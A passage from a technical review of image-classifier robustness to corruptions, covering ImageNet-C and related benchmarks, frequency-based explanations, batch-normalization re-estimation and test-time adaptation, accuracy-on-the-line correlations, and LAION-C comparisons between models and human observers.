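Other recent papers include the four types in the test. *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) averages accuracy over all 19 corruptions, which leaves none in reserve for tuning. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) also describes ImageNet-C as a set of 19 corruptions.

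### A 2026 method on four suites of corruptions

Recent papers often report results on several corruption suites, which shows how a gain shrinks as the test moves away from ImageNet-C. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, change the first stage of a network early in training. Their method compares how each group of filters responds to a clean image and to a corrupted copy, and keeps the filters whose responses change least. It then fills the remaining places with flipped, transposed and reshuffled copies of the filters it kept, and by default freezes the result for the rest of training.

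They tested 28 combinations of network and training method on four suites, with and without this step. ImageNetV2-C applies the 15 ImageNet-C corruption types to a newer set of photographs. They used 12 types from ImageNet-3DCC, the suite based on scene geometry. The table averages their published mCE scores over the 28 combinations.

| Suite | What is new compared with ImageNet-C | Average gain in mCE | Combinations that improved |
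|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | – | 3.3 | 28 of 28 |
| ImageNetV2-C | Photographs | 2.7 | 28 of 28 |
| ImageNet-3DCC | Corruptions, partly similar | 1.3 | 26 of 28 |
| ImageNet-C-bar | Corruptions, chosen to be dissimilar | 0.7 | 16 of 28 |

The method's gain shrank by about a fifth on new photographs and by about four fifths on dissimilar corruptions. On ImageNet-C-bar, ten combinations got worse and two did not change. An AugMix-trained ResNet-50, for instance, gained 4.7 points on ImageNet-C but lost 0.6 on ImageNet-C-bar. The largest losses were about a point, so the method rarely does serious harm. Its improvements are inconsistent on this suite, although Yang and colleagues describe them as consistent. The method also lowered clean accuracy for most networks, by 1.2 points for the standard ResNet-50.

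The way they developed the method helps explain the pattern. To select filters, they used corrupted copies that combine changed contrast with added noise, both of which ImageNet-C contains in some form. They chose that combination and several other settings after comparing scores on ImageNet, ImageNet-C and ImageNetV2-C, so ImageNet-C served as a development set. For a ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe, the three noise types and pixelation accounted for 79% of the total improvement over the 15 corruption types, while errors on snow, fog and brightness rose.

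### Splitting corruption types into validation and test sets

Mintun and colleagues compare the use of augmentation to make a network robust with ordinary machine learning, treating the augmentations as a training set and the corruptions as a test set. Both sets are tiny, with about ten basic operations in several augmentation schemes and 15 corruption types in ImageNet-C. With so few examples, developers would normally make choices on a separate validation set and use the test set only once. Mintun and colleagues propose that developers do the same with corruption types, tuning on one group and reporting results on another, dissimilar group, with both applied to the same photographs.

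AugMix's average gain on ImageNet-C-bar is 5.3 points, and its error varied by about 0.2 points over five training runs. That variation reflects only chance in training. Across the ten individual corruptions, AugMix's results range from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 25.4. If the ten were a random sample of possible corruptions, the standard error of the average gain would be about 2.6 points, more than ten times the variation between runs. Mintun and colleagues did not sample them randomly but chose them to be distant from ImageNet-C. Still, the calculation shows how strongly the average depends on which corruptions a benchmark includes.

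A held-out set of corruptions becomes a second development set once developers use it to compare versions of a method. This happened to ImageNet-C, and it can happen to ImageNet-C-bar, which has been public since 2021. Testers can delay this by keeping some corruption types unpublished. They can also use the selection procedure to generate a new set of dissimilar types for a particular system, a check that Mintun and colleagues recommend for systems claimed to be robust. Their example is a driving system that passes the common benchmarks but fails on glare.

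## Frequency analysis and other explanations of the pattern

Training on one kind of noise usually helps with other noises, often helps with compression or some blurs, and can make a network worse at fog. Researchers have offered two main explanations. The first is that some corruptions change fine detail in an image, while others change broad patterns of light and dark. The second is that a corruption shifts the numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next.

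### An image as a sum of waves

Any image is a sum of wave patterns, and the Fourier transform calculates the strength and position of each wave. A low-frequency wave changes slowly across the picture, like the shift from bright sky to dark ground. A high-frequency wave alternates every few pixels and contributes edges, texture and grain. Photographs have most of their energy in the low frequencies.

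Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, applied the transform to the change that a corruption makes, which is the difference $C(X) - X$ between the corrupted image and the original. Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly over all frequencies, so it has far more high-frequency energy than a photograph. Many blurs remove or alter fine detail, so their changes are also largely high-frequency. Fog and contrast mostly change the low frequencies. As a measure, they used the fraction

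$$\frac{\|H(C(X)-X)\|^2}{\|C(X)-X\|^2},$$

where $H$ filters out the lowest frequencies and $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of the squared pixel values. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) reports a similar division for ImageNet-C at severity 1, with noise and blur on the high side and fog, frost, brightness and contrast on the low side.

Yin and colleagues trained ImageNet classifiers on heavily filtered images and found that networks can learn from either low or high frequencies alone. Accuracy was above 30% on low-frequency images that looked like blobs of colour, and above 50% on high-frequency images in which people could barely see anything. A network can therefore come to depend on detail that a little noise destroys and that a person would not notice was missing.

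### The Fourier heat map

To find out which frequencies a network depends on, Yin and colleagues add one wave at a time to the test images. For each frequency $(i,j)$ they construct a wave pattern $U_{i,j}$ of length 1 and compute

$$\widetilde{X}_{i,j} = X + r\,v\,U_{i,j},$$

where $r$ is randomly $+1$ or $-1$ and $v$ sets the strength. They record the network's error rate on the altered images, repeat this for every frequency, and plot the error rates as colours on a grid with the lowest frequencies in the middle.

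The ImageNet tests used $v = 15.7$. If that applies to each colour channel separately, the typical change per pixel is $15.7/224 \approx 0.07$, slightly less than Gaussian noise at severity 1. Some of these waves still do more damage than much stronger random noise. They cut accuracy to below 30%, whereas an ordinary ResNet-50 averages 45% on Gaussian noise over all five severities.

On CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues compared an ordinary network, a network trained with Gaussian noise, and an adversarially trained network, whose training images contain small changes computed to fool it. The ordinary network was highly sensitive to changes at all but the lowest frequencies. The other two were much more robust at high frequencies and somewhat less robust at the lowest. With noise confined to the very lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as either of the other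 two.

### Gains on noise, losses on fog and contrast

The same trade-off appears on the benchmark corruptions. The table shows percent accuracy averaged over the five severities. The last row averages 15 corruption types for CIFAR-10-C and 12 for ImageNet-C.

| Corruption | CIFAR-10-C, ordinary | CIFAR-10-C, noise-trained | CIFAR-10-C, adversarially trained | ImageNet-C, ordinary | ImageNet-C, noise-trained |
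|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 76.2 | 74.3 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 | 42.9 | 68.2 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 83.1 | 68.8 | 42.1 | 67.9 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 41.9 | 52.2 |
| Defocus blur | 84.6 | 83.7 | 83.6 | 50.2 | 52.9 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 89.8 | 85.3 | 58.3 | 61.7 |
| JPEG | 80.1 | 90.8 | 85.4 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 57.2 | 47.4 |
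| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 | 44.5 | 35.8 |
| Average | 77.3 | 82.9 | 81.0 | 50.9 | 57.4 |

Noise training raised accuracy on shot noise by 25 points on both CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C. It lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10-C by 18 points for fog and 25 for contrast, and on ImageNet-C by 10 points for fog and 9 for contrast. Yin and colleagues explain that noise makes fine detail unreliable, so the network learns to rely on broad patterns instead, which fog and low contrast disturb. This explanation also fits the overlap that Laugros and colleagues found among noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression.

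Yin and colleagues tested the explanation by imposing the same bias directly, with a filter that removed high frequencies from images before they reached the network. On CIFAR-10-C, accuracy rose from 67.7% to 74.5% on shot noise and from 84.6% to 90.6% on defocus blur, but fell from 90.0% to 81.9% on fog and from 82.3% to 69.2% on contrast. On ImageNet, a filter that removed only the lowest frequencies had the opposite effect, raising accuracy from 57.2% to 64.6% on fog and from 44.5% to 49.1% on contrast, and lowering it from 44.9% to 39.8% on Gaussian noise.

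A developer can avoid the trade-off with more varied augmentation. Yin and colleagues removed the brightness and contrast operations from AutoAugment and trained a network with the remaining ones. It reached 94.6% accuracy on fog and 95.3% on contrast in CIFAR-10-C, and did worse than the ordinary network only on pixelation.

### What the frequency account does not predict

Frequency alone does not explain how robustness carries over, since training on noise with the same frequencies as fog can make a network less accurate on fog. Yin and colleagues made such "fog noise" by matching the average strength of fog at every frequency, and trained a CIFAR-10 network with it. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on fog fell from 94.0% to 81.2% at severity 3 and from 74.3% to 46.3% at severity 5. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more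 easily than low ones, because photographs carry most of their information in the low ones.

The formula for contrast suggests another reason. Reducing contrast moves every pixel toward the image's mean $m$, so $x' = m + a(x - m)$ with $a < 1$, and the change is

$$x' - x = -(1-a)(x - m).$$

Reducing a photograph's contrast amounts to adding a faded negative of the photograph to itself. This change counts as low-frequency only because photographs are mostly low-frequency, and it weakens all frequencies by the same proportion. Random noise with the same spectrum instead covers the object with unrelated blotches. Fog reduces contrast and adds a cloud pattern, so noise matched to its spectrum imitates only part of its effect.

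Blurs also fit the account poorly. On CIFAR-10-C, noise training raised accuracy on glass blur by 24 points but lowered it by 1 point on defocus blur and 4 on motion blur. The heat map measures a network's response to added waves, but blur mostly removes them.

In an appendix, Yin and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on every available corruption type except one and tested them on the missing type at the same severity. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 90.2% on impulse noise and from 82.3% to 90.2% on contrast. Accuracy on fog barely changed, from 90.0% to 90.6%, although the training set contained contrast and brightness changes. However, it had only about five points to gain because clean accuracy was about 95%. Geirhos and colleagues also trained networks on every distortion but one, with much harsher noise, and those networks stayed near chance on the noise left out.

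Later studies have given the account mixed support. *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers* (2022) describes training that biases networks toward low frequencies, tested on four datasets of small images. The training improved robustness to high-frequency corruptions but reduced accuracy on low-frequency ones, as Yin and colleagues would expect. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found that which frequencies a network is sensitive to depends on its dataset, training method and design, so a heat map for one network is weak evidence about another.

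*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) provides the least favourable test. It compared 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in their training. Gavrikov and Keuper measured how much of its clean accuracy each network kept on images with only low or only high frequencies, and compared this with its accuracy on several groups of benchmarks. No single bias predicted generalisation across all of them, and many previously reported correlations disappeared when the architecture was held constant. To their surprise, a bias toward high frequencies correlated with generalisation.

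The study's robustness score averages results on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-C-bar and ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that are hard to classify. In such an average, a loss on fog can cancel out a gain on noise. The study is therefore evidence against using frequency bias as a general predictor of robustness, but it is less informative about which corruptions an augmentation will make a model more or less robust to.

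### Shifted activation statistics

The second explanation starts from batch normalization, a step in ResNet-50 and many other convolutional networks. Each filter in a network produces a grid of responses called a feature map. Batch normalization puts these responses on a standard scale before the next layer receives them:

$$z' = \frac{z - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

During training, the network computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ from the current batch of images. After training, it uses fixed values estimated from the training set. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a filter's responses have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on clean photographs, and a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 on noisy ones. With the stored values from clean photographs, a typical noisy response of 5 becomes $(5-2)/1 = 3$, which later layers rarely received as input in training. With values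 computed from noisy images, it becomes $(5-5)/2 = 0$.

Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, passed corrupted images through a trained network, computed new means and standard deviations, and classified the images with those in place of the original ones. This needs no labels and changes no weights. It lowered the mCE of all 25 ready-made ImageNet networks they tried, typically by about 10 points. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020), a concurrent study, also reports a significant improvement.

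| Network | mCE, stored statistics | mCE, re-estimated statistics |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 62.2 |
| ResNet-50 with ANT | 63.4 | 53.6 |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 65.3 | 51.0 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.6 | 45.4 |
| ResNeXt-101, ImageNet only | 66.6 | 56.7 |
| ResNeXt-101, 3.5 billion Instagram images | 51.7 | 51.6 |
| Larger ResNeXt-101, 3.5 billion Instagram images | 45.7 | 47.3 |

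An ordinary ResNet-50 with re-estimated statistics, trained without any corrupted images, slightly outperformed one that had gone through ANT's noise training but used its stored statistics.

Few images are enough if the new statistics are blended with the stored ones. For $n$ test images, Schneider and colleagues use

$$\bar\mu = (1-w)\,\mu_s + w\,\mu_t, \qquad \bar\sigma^2 = (1-w)\,\sigma_s^2 + w\,\sigma_t^2, \qquad w = \frac{n}{n+N},$$

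where $s$ marks the stored values, $t$ marks those from the test images, and $N$ controls how much the stored values count. From a single image with $N = 1$, so that the new and stored values count equally, ResNet-50's mCE rises to 117.8, worse than AlexNet. With $N = 16$ it falls to 71.4. Eight images bring it to 65.0, and little improvement remains after 32 to 64.

### How much of the failure the shift explains

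If corruption had destroyed all the information the network uses, rescaling its responses could not have helped. Schneider and colleagues conclude that the features are still present in the corrupted images and that shifted means and variances explain most of the loss, but their figures support a weaker claim. Corruption lowers ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 39.2%. Re-estimating the means and variances raises it to 50.7%, which recovers 11.5 of the 36.9 points lost, or about 31%. The remaining loss may come from lost information, from features that respond badly to corruption, or from shifts that a mean and a variance do not capture.

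Batch normalization is not the root cause either. Two ResNet-50 designs without it had mCEs of 72.0 and 72.4, only slightly better than the 76.7 with it. These networks presumably undergo similar shifts, but they have no stored statistics that a tester can replace.

The shifts help explain why transfer follows groups. Schneider and colleagues compared the re-estimated statistics for every corruption and severity, using a map that places similar sets close together. The noise, blur and weather corruptions each formed a cluster, but the digital ones did not. Schneider and colleagues suggest that training on Gaussian noise moves a network's statistics toward those suited to other types of noise, which would account for the transfer that Rusak and colleagues observed. Such maps can exaggerate clusters, so the evidence is only suggestive.

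They also used the size of the shift to predict errors without labels. For one feature map, the squared distance between the clean and corrupted statistics is

$$\widetilde W^2 = \left(\frac{\mu_t - \mu_s}{\sigma_s}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\sigma_t}{\sigma_s} - 1\right)^2 .$$

For each group, they fitted a straight line between distance and error over the five severities of its reserved corruption type, such as speckle noise for the noise group, and used it to predict the errors on the group's other types. The predictions missed by an average of 5.8 percentage points for noise, 7.0 for digital corruptions, 11.0 for blur and 11.2 for weather, and were too low on average in every group. For weather, the predicted error averaged 42.9%, while the true average was 53.9%. The same distance corresponded to about 1.5 times as much added error for blur as for noise, so to predict the error on a new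 corruption, a tester has to know which group it belongs to.

Re-estimation only works when the images in a batch share the same kind of degradation. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all corruptions and severities together, re-estimation only lowered ResNet-50's error from 61.1% to 60.9%, probably because no single set of statistics fitted the mixture. On ImageNet-A the error stayed above 99%. Networks trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images gained nothing, perhaps because training on such varied data had already removed most of the shift.

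### Test-time adaptation in 2025 and 2026

Researchers call any method that adjusts a network on unlabelled test images test-time adaptation. Besides re-estimating the statistics, many recent methods update a few weights. TENT, the usual baseline, adjusts the scale and offset that follow each normalization step, so as to reduce the entropy of the network's predictions:

$$-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{c=1}^{C} p(c \mid x_i)\,\log p(c \mid x_i),$$

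where $B$ is the number of images in the batch, $C$ the number of classes, and $p(c \mid x_i)$ the probability that the network gives class $c$ for image $x_i$. Entropy is low when the network puts nearly all its probability on one class, so TENT makes predictions more confident whether or not they are right.

Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested re-estimation, TENT and a more selective method called EATA on all 75 conditions of CIFAR-10-C, using a WideResNet-28-10 and batches of 200 images. Re-estimation alone raised average accuracy by 12.2 points and TENT raised it by 13.3, so most of TENT's benefit came from re-estimation. EATA performed almost identically to re-estimation. TENT gained 28 points on noise, 15 on blur, 8 on digital corruptions and 5 on weather. On impulse noise at severity 5, it raised accuracy from 27.1%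 to 67.0%.

Each method also lowered accuracy on six or seven of the 75 conditions, all mild cases of brightness, fog, contrast or defocus blur where the unadapted network was already at least 90% accurate. The losses were small, and TENT's largest was 1.1 points, on the mildest brightness change. The study covers one network on tiny images, and every batch contained only one corruption at one severity.

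The failures are much larger for models trained on web-scale data, such as CLIP, which learned to match images with captions and classifies a picture by comparing it with phrases like "a photo of a dog". Zeng, Bao and colleagues (2026) used a transformer version of such a model in *Subspace Alignment for Vision-Language Model Test-time Adaptation*.

| Accuracy (%) | Unadapted | TENT |
|---|---|---|
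| ImageNet-C, Gaussian noise | 11.1 | 5.2 |
| ImageNet-C, average of 15 types | 24.5 | 25.2 |
| CIFAR-10-C, Gaussian noise | 37.9 | 15.4 |
| CIFAR-10-C, defocus blur | 71.7 | 81.4 |
| CIFAR-10-C, contrast | 62.4 | 80.7 |
| CIFAR-10-C, average of 15 types | 61.2 | 61.9 |

TENT did the most harm on noise, the group where it had helped the WideResNet most. Transformers of this type normalise each image separately, so they have no stored batch statistics to correct, and TENT can use only the model's own predictions. When most of those predictions are wrong, making the model more confident reinforces its mistakes. Zeng and colleagues first align the image features with the text features and reach 32.2% on ImageNet-C and 76.3% on CIFAR-10-C, so careful adaptation can still help these models.

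Adaptation can also make a network's confidence misleading. Nam and colleagues measured calibration error, the gap between how confident a network is and how often it is right. On CIFAR-10-C images with Gaussian noise, calibration error tripled as TENT continued adapting, because the network became overconfident. A system that refers only its uncertain cases to a person would then refer too few.

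Many evaluations also assume favourable conditions. *Tempora* (2026) tests nine methods under time limits but resets them between corruptions, whereas in the field nothing signals that conditions have changed. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) distinguishes the "mild" setting, with one corruption per batch and randomly ordered classes, from "wild" settings with unbalanced classes, mixed corruptions or one image at a time. Guha Majumdar and Saha found no collapse when they ran a network through 256 batches without a reset, but each corruption lasted for 32 consecutive batches.

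### Theoretical bounds

A tester would ideally have a guarantee that a low error on corruption A limits the error on corruption B. One such inequality always holds. Let $P_A$ and $P_B$ be the distributions of labelled images under the two corruptions. For any classifier $f$,

$$\mathrm{err}_B(f) \le \mathrm{err}_A(f) + \mathrm{TV}(P_A, P_B),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P_A$ and $P_B$ give to any one event. A mistake by $f$ is such an event, so its probability cannot differ by more than TV. But a simple program can tell noisy images from blurred ones almost every time, which puts TV close to 1, and the inequality then permits an error of 100% on B. The same happens with two clearly different strengths of the same noise. A useful bound needs further assumptions about the classifier or the corruptions.

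*Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (2021) gives an error bound that assumes "corruption coverage", meaning that the alterations used in training cover the test corruption and never change an image's correct label. According to its appendix, this assumption can be unreasonable in practice. Gaussian noise, for instance, has no upper limit, so some draws will obliterate the object. In a relaxed version, if a share $\gamma$ of images lies close to the boundary between classes and an alteration changes the label with probability $1 - \alpha$, the bound grows by at most $\gamma + 1 - \alpha$. With 5% of images near a boundary and a 2% chance of a changed label, that is at most 7 percentage points. The relaxed version still requires training to cover the test corruption, a condition that fails when a degradation is unforeseen.

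Schneider and colleagues prove a bound for re-estimation, but on the statistics and not on the error. For a single feature with normally distributed responses, the expected squared distance between the blended statistics and the true ones is at least

$$L = \left(\sigma_t - \sqrt{(1-w)\,\sigma_s^2 + w\left(1-\tfrac{1}{n}\right)\sigma_t^2}\right)^2 + (1-w)^2(\mu_s-\mu_t)^2 + \frac{w^2}{n}\,\sigma_t^2 ,$$

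where $w = n/(n+N)$ is again the weight of the new statistics. A similar expression limits the distance from above. The middle term is the cost of trusting outdated statistics, and it grows with $N$. The last term is the cost of estimating from few images, and with $N = 0$ it equals $\sigma_t^2/n$. The formula explains why blending helps when images are scarce. It ignores the structure of the network, however, and its link to classification error is the roughly linear relation seen in ImageNet-C, whose slope differs between groups of corruptions.

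## Comparisons across many models, and with human observers

Score agreement is easier to measure than training transfer because testers can run existing models instead of training new ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich saw an early sign of such agreement in 2019, and larger comparisons since then have found close agreement for many corruptions but much looser agreement for noise.

### Clean accuracy as a common cause

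Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, assembled more than 3,000 trained models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large convolutional networks and vision transformers. They plotted each model's accuracy on each altered test set against its accuracy on ordinary test images. They rescaled both axes with the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. A rise from 95% to 97.5% is then about as long as a rise from 50% to 62%.

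On many test sets the models fell almost exactly on a straight line. Miller and colleagues measured the fit with $R^2$, the share of the variation in one accuracy that the line accounts for. On CIFAR-10-C it was 0.990 for fog and 0.940 for brightness, but only 0.44 for Gaussian noise. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line. The fit was generally tighter on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C, and Miller and colleagues could not explain why.

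Two corruptions that both follow clean accuracy must also follow each other. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are their correlations with clean accuracy, the correlation $r_{12}$ between them lies in the range

$$r_1 r_2 \pm \sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)} .$$

The correlation works out to at least 0.94 for fog and brightness, and to between 0.59 and 0.73 for fog and Gaussian noise. These figures are approximate because the fits did not all use the same set of models. A tester who already has fog results would therefore learn little more about how the models rank from a brightness test, but would still need a noise test.

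*STAMP* (2026) also found that one quantity can rank models on many corruptions. It calculated a score for each of 27 models without using any test images. Spearman's rank correlation between this score and the models' performance on each ImageNet-C corruption was lowest for contrast (0.756), highest for brightness (0.929) and about 0.89 for each of the three noises. The formula above also applies to rank correlations, so the rankings on brightness and Gaussian noise must have a correlation of at least 0.66. For contrast and Gaussian noise, the guaranteed minimum is only 0.38, although the true value may be much higher.

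Correlations like these depend on the choice of models. A collection that runs from nearest-neighbour methods to modern transformers has a wide range of clean accuracy, which makes agreement look strong. The range is much narrower among five similar products that a buyer might compare. Gavrikov and Keuper compared 48 networks of a single design and found that many reported correlations disappeared. Including networks trained on corruptions also weakens the agreement. Yin and colleagues found that training on noise improves a network on noise but can harm it on fog, so with such networks included, the fog ranking predicts the noise ranking less well.

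### Why Gaussian noise breaks the line

Miller and colleagues explain the lines with a simple model. An image $x$ belongs to one of two classes, $y = 1$ or $y = -1$, and its pixel values follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu y$ and variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ guesses the sign of $\theta^\top x$, and its accuracy is

$$\mathrm{acc}_D(\theta) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta^\top \mu}{\|\theta\|\,\sigma}\right).$$

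Suppose a corruption multiplies the mean by $\alpha$, adds a random vector of length $\beta$, and multiplies the standard deviation by $\gamma$. With many pixels, the random vector is almost certainly at nearly a right angle to $\theta$ and hardly matters. What remains is

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{D'}(\theta)) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_D(\theta)),$$

which is a straight line on probit axes with the same slope for every classifier. With $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\gamma = 1$, a classifier that is 95% accurate on clean images scores about 87.5% on corrupted ones, and one that is 90% accurate scores about 81.5%.

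Real photographs vary far more in some directions than in others, because most of their energy is in broad patterns of light and dark. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix that describes this variation. Gaussian noise adds the same variance $\tau^2$ in every direction, so the variance of the classifier's output grows by the factor

$$1 + \frac{\tau^2\|\theta\|^2}{\theta^\top \Sigma\, \theta},$$

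which now depends on $\theta$. Two classifiers can be equally accurate on clean images while one relies on fine detail, where photographs vary little and the noise is relatively large. With invented numbers, if the factor is 2 for that classifier and 1.25 for the other, and both are 95% accurate on clean images, noise lowers them to about 88% and 93%.

Miller and colleagues tested this explanation by giving the noise the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images, and the $R^2$ of the linear fit rose from 0.44 to 0.93. This supports the frequency account in the previous section, since noise separates models by how much they depend on fine detail. The theoretical model behind the explanation covers only linear classifiers and two classes, and it does not predict which real corruptions will follow the line.

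Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that the trend can even reverse. Noisy training data combined with irrelevant features can make clean accuracy and accuracy on unfamiliar images negatively correlated. When the two accuracies do follow a line across models, testers may be able to find that line without labels. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) compares its slope with the slope of a second line, for how often pairs of models give the same answer.

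### People against the networks of 2018

The best model in a ranking may still perform poorly. Geirhos and colleagues, who found almost no transfer between two noises in their training experiments, also measured how well people recognise degraded photographs. They ran twelve laboratory experiments, most with five or six observers, for a total of 82,880 trials. On each trial, an observer saw a photograph for 200 milliseconds, then a noise pattern that interrupted further processing, and chose one of 16 classes. Three networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs (ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet) classified the same kinds of image.

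People and networks did about equally well on greyscale and false-colour images. People did slightly better at low contrast, with phase noise, and on images altered to have equal energy at each frequency. They did much better on uniform noise, blur, images with only fine detail, rotated images and three distortions that scramble the picture locally. As images got worse, the networks' answers were increasingly concentrated in a few classes, while people's answers stayed spread fairly evenly.

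Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is a little unfair to the networks, because people have seen rain, darkness and blur all their lives. Training on hundreds of millions of web images exposes a network to some of the same conditions.

### LAION-C and why blur is no longer new

*LAION-C* argues that ImageNet-C can't test how models trained on web-scale data handle unfamiliar kinds of images. A search of LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned web images, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions easily found noisy, blurred, foggy and blocky pictures. A model trained on these pictures may do well on JPEG damage because it has seen it before. Scores on ImageNet-C have also bunched together. When the task was reduced to 16 classes, the models' ImageNet-C results levelled off, while the same models differed widely on the paper's new test.

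They also measured how far each benchmark is from web images. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) summarises a collection by the mean $m$ and covariance $S$ of the features that a trained network computes from its images:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|m_1 - m_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(S_1 + S_2 - 2\,(S_1 S_2)^{1/2}\right).$$

The distance from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for LAION-C. Clean ImageNet photographs also differ from typical web images, so without a figure for them it is unclear how much of the 40 comes from the corruptions. The comparison is stronger evidence for the ordering of the two benchmarks than for the claim that ImageNet-C is entirely familiar.

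LAION-C has six distortions that are unlikely to occur on the web, each at five strengths.

| Distortion | What it does | Weakest to strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another photograph of similar average colour | Tiles 4 to 28 pixels wide |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the image as short strokes in the local average colour | 224 to 60 columns |
| Glitched | Shifts regions sideways, separates the colours and adds horizontal lines | 4 to 20 regions |
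| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens or darkens the cells of a 14-by-14 grid | By 50 to as much as 255 grey levels |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the image with circles, squares and stars | 150 to 1,000 shapes |
| Stickers | Pastes on small pieces of other photographs | 100 to 1,200 pieces |

The paper describes the mosaic setting as the number of tiles per side in one place and as the tile size in another. Only tile size fits the results, since accuracy falls as the setting rises. At the weakest setting, shapes and stickers already hide more than 60% of the object. The researchers set the top level so that either people or a mid-sized transformer could only guess. They applied all the degradations to 4,368 ImageNet photographs in 16 classes, which makes 131,040 images.

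### The best models match the best people

The researchers evaluated 58 models and collected 11,400 trials from 19 people. Participants had 2.5 seconds to look at each image, over twelve times as long as in the 2018 experiments. The researchers also fine-tuned one model, ViT-H, on more than 336,000 images with the LAION-C distortions, to check that the distorted images still contained enough information to be recognisable. Scores are percentages averaged over the five distortion strengths, and guessing gives 6.25%.

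| | Mosaic | Vertical lines | Glitched | Checkerboard | Shapes | Stickers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 28.0 | 18.8 | 20.8 | 23.4 | 21.2 | 7.0 | 19.9 |
| BEiT-v2-L | 52.4 | 44.8 | 63.2 | 70.2 | 11.8 | 43.8 | 47.7 |
| ViT-H, 2 billion web images | 45.2 | 51.2 | 69.8 | 88.2 | 64.4 | 24.6 | 57.3 |
| EVA02-L | 53.6 | 58.2 | 78.2 | 93.6 | 76.4 | 40.6 | 66.8 |
| EVA-G | 48.8 | 53.6 | 70.8 | 97.2 | 81.0 | 53.4 | 67.5 |
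| GPT-4o | 42.8 | 45.4 | 65.1 | 80.1 | 54.2 | 36.5 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34.9 | 37.0 | 46.2 | 84.4 | 60.9 | 38.1 | 50.2 |
| Average person | 50.8 | 43.6 | 71.0 | 53.1 | 34.3 | 29.1 | 47.0 |
| Best person | 58.0 | 55.3 | 78.7 | 63.4 | 40.4 | 35.7 | 55.2 |
| ViT-H after fine-tuning | 80.6 | 93.6 | 96.8 | 97.8 | 89.8 | 67.4 | 87.7 |

The best models and the best people were close on the mosaic, vertical lines and glitched images. On the other three distortions the best models were far ahead, by 41 points on shapes. In 2018, people had the advantage on most distortions, and they still beat every model on the strongest vertical lines. The "best person" is a composite, because each participant saw only two of the six distortions. Each column therefore gives the best of about six people.

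Fine-tuning raised ViT-H's average by 30 points and lowered its accuracy on clean images from 99.8% to 99.2%. On the strongest vertical lines, its accuracy rose from 19.4% to 90.0%. The images therefore contained far more usable information than the original model, or any person, had extracted. The researchers warn that the fine-tuned model probably uses cues that people wouldn't. They suspect the same of some ordinary models, because a few still classify images in which stickers hide nearly the whole object, probably by using the bits of background still visible. Relying on background would be a weakness in a system that has to recognise a vehicle in unfamiliar surroundings.

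The researchers also checked whether people and models fail on the same images. They used error consistency, $\kappa = (p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance given their accuracies. $\kappa$ never rose much above 0.4, so even models that match people's accuracy make different mistakes. For example, two observers who are right on 47% and 67% of images would agree on 49% by chance, and with a $\kappa$ of 0.3 they would agree on only 64%.

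### Score agreement on unfamiliar distortions

*LAION-C* also compares how 40 models rank on its own corruptions and on the very different ones in ImageNet-C. The two rankings had a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.66, which is the share of model pairs that both tests put in the same order minus the share that they order differently. The model that did better on ImageNet-C therefore also did better on LAION-C in about 83% of pairs.

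The table compares the six distortions using Spearman's correlation between the rankings of 16 models on each distortion, calculated from the models' published scores.

| | Vertical lines | Glitched | Checkerboard | Shapes | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Vertical lines | | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
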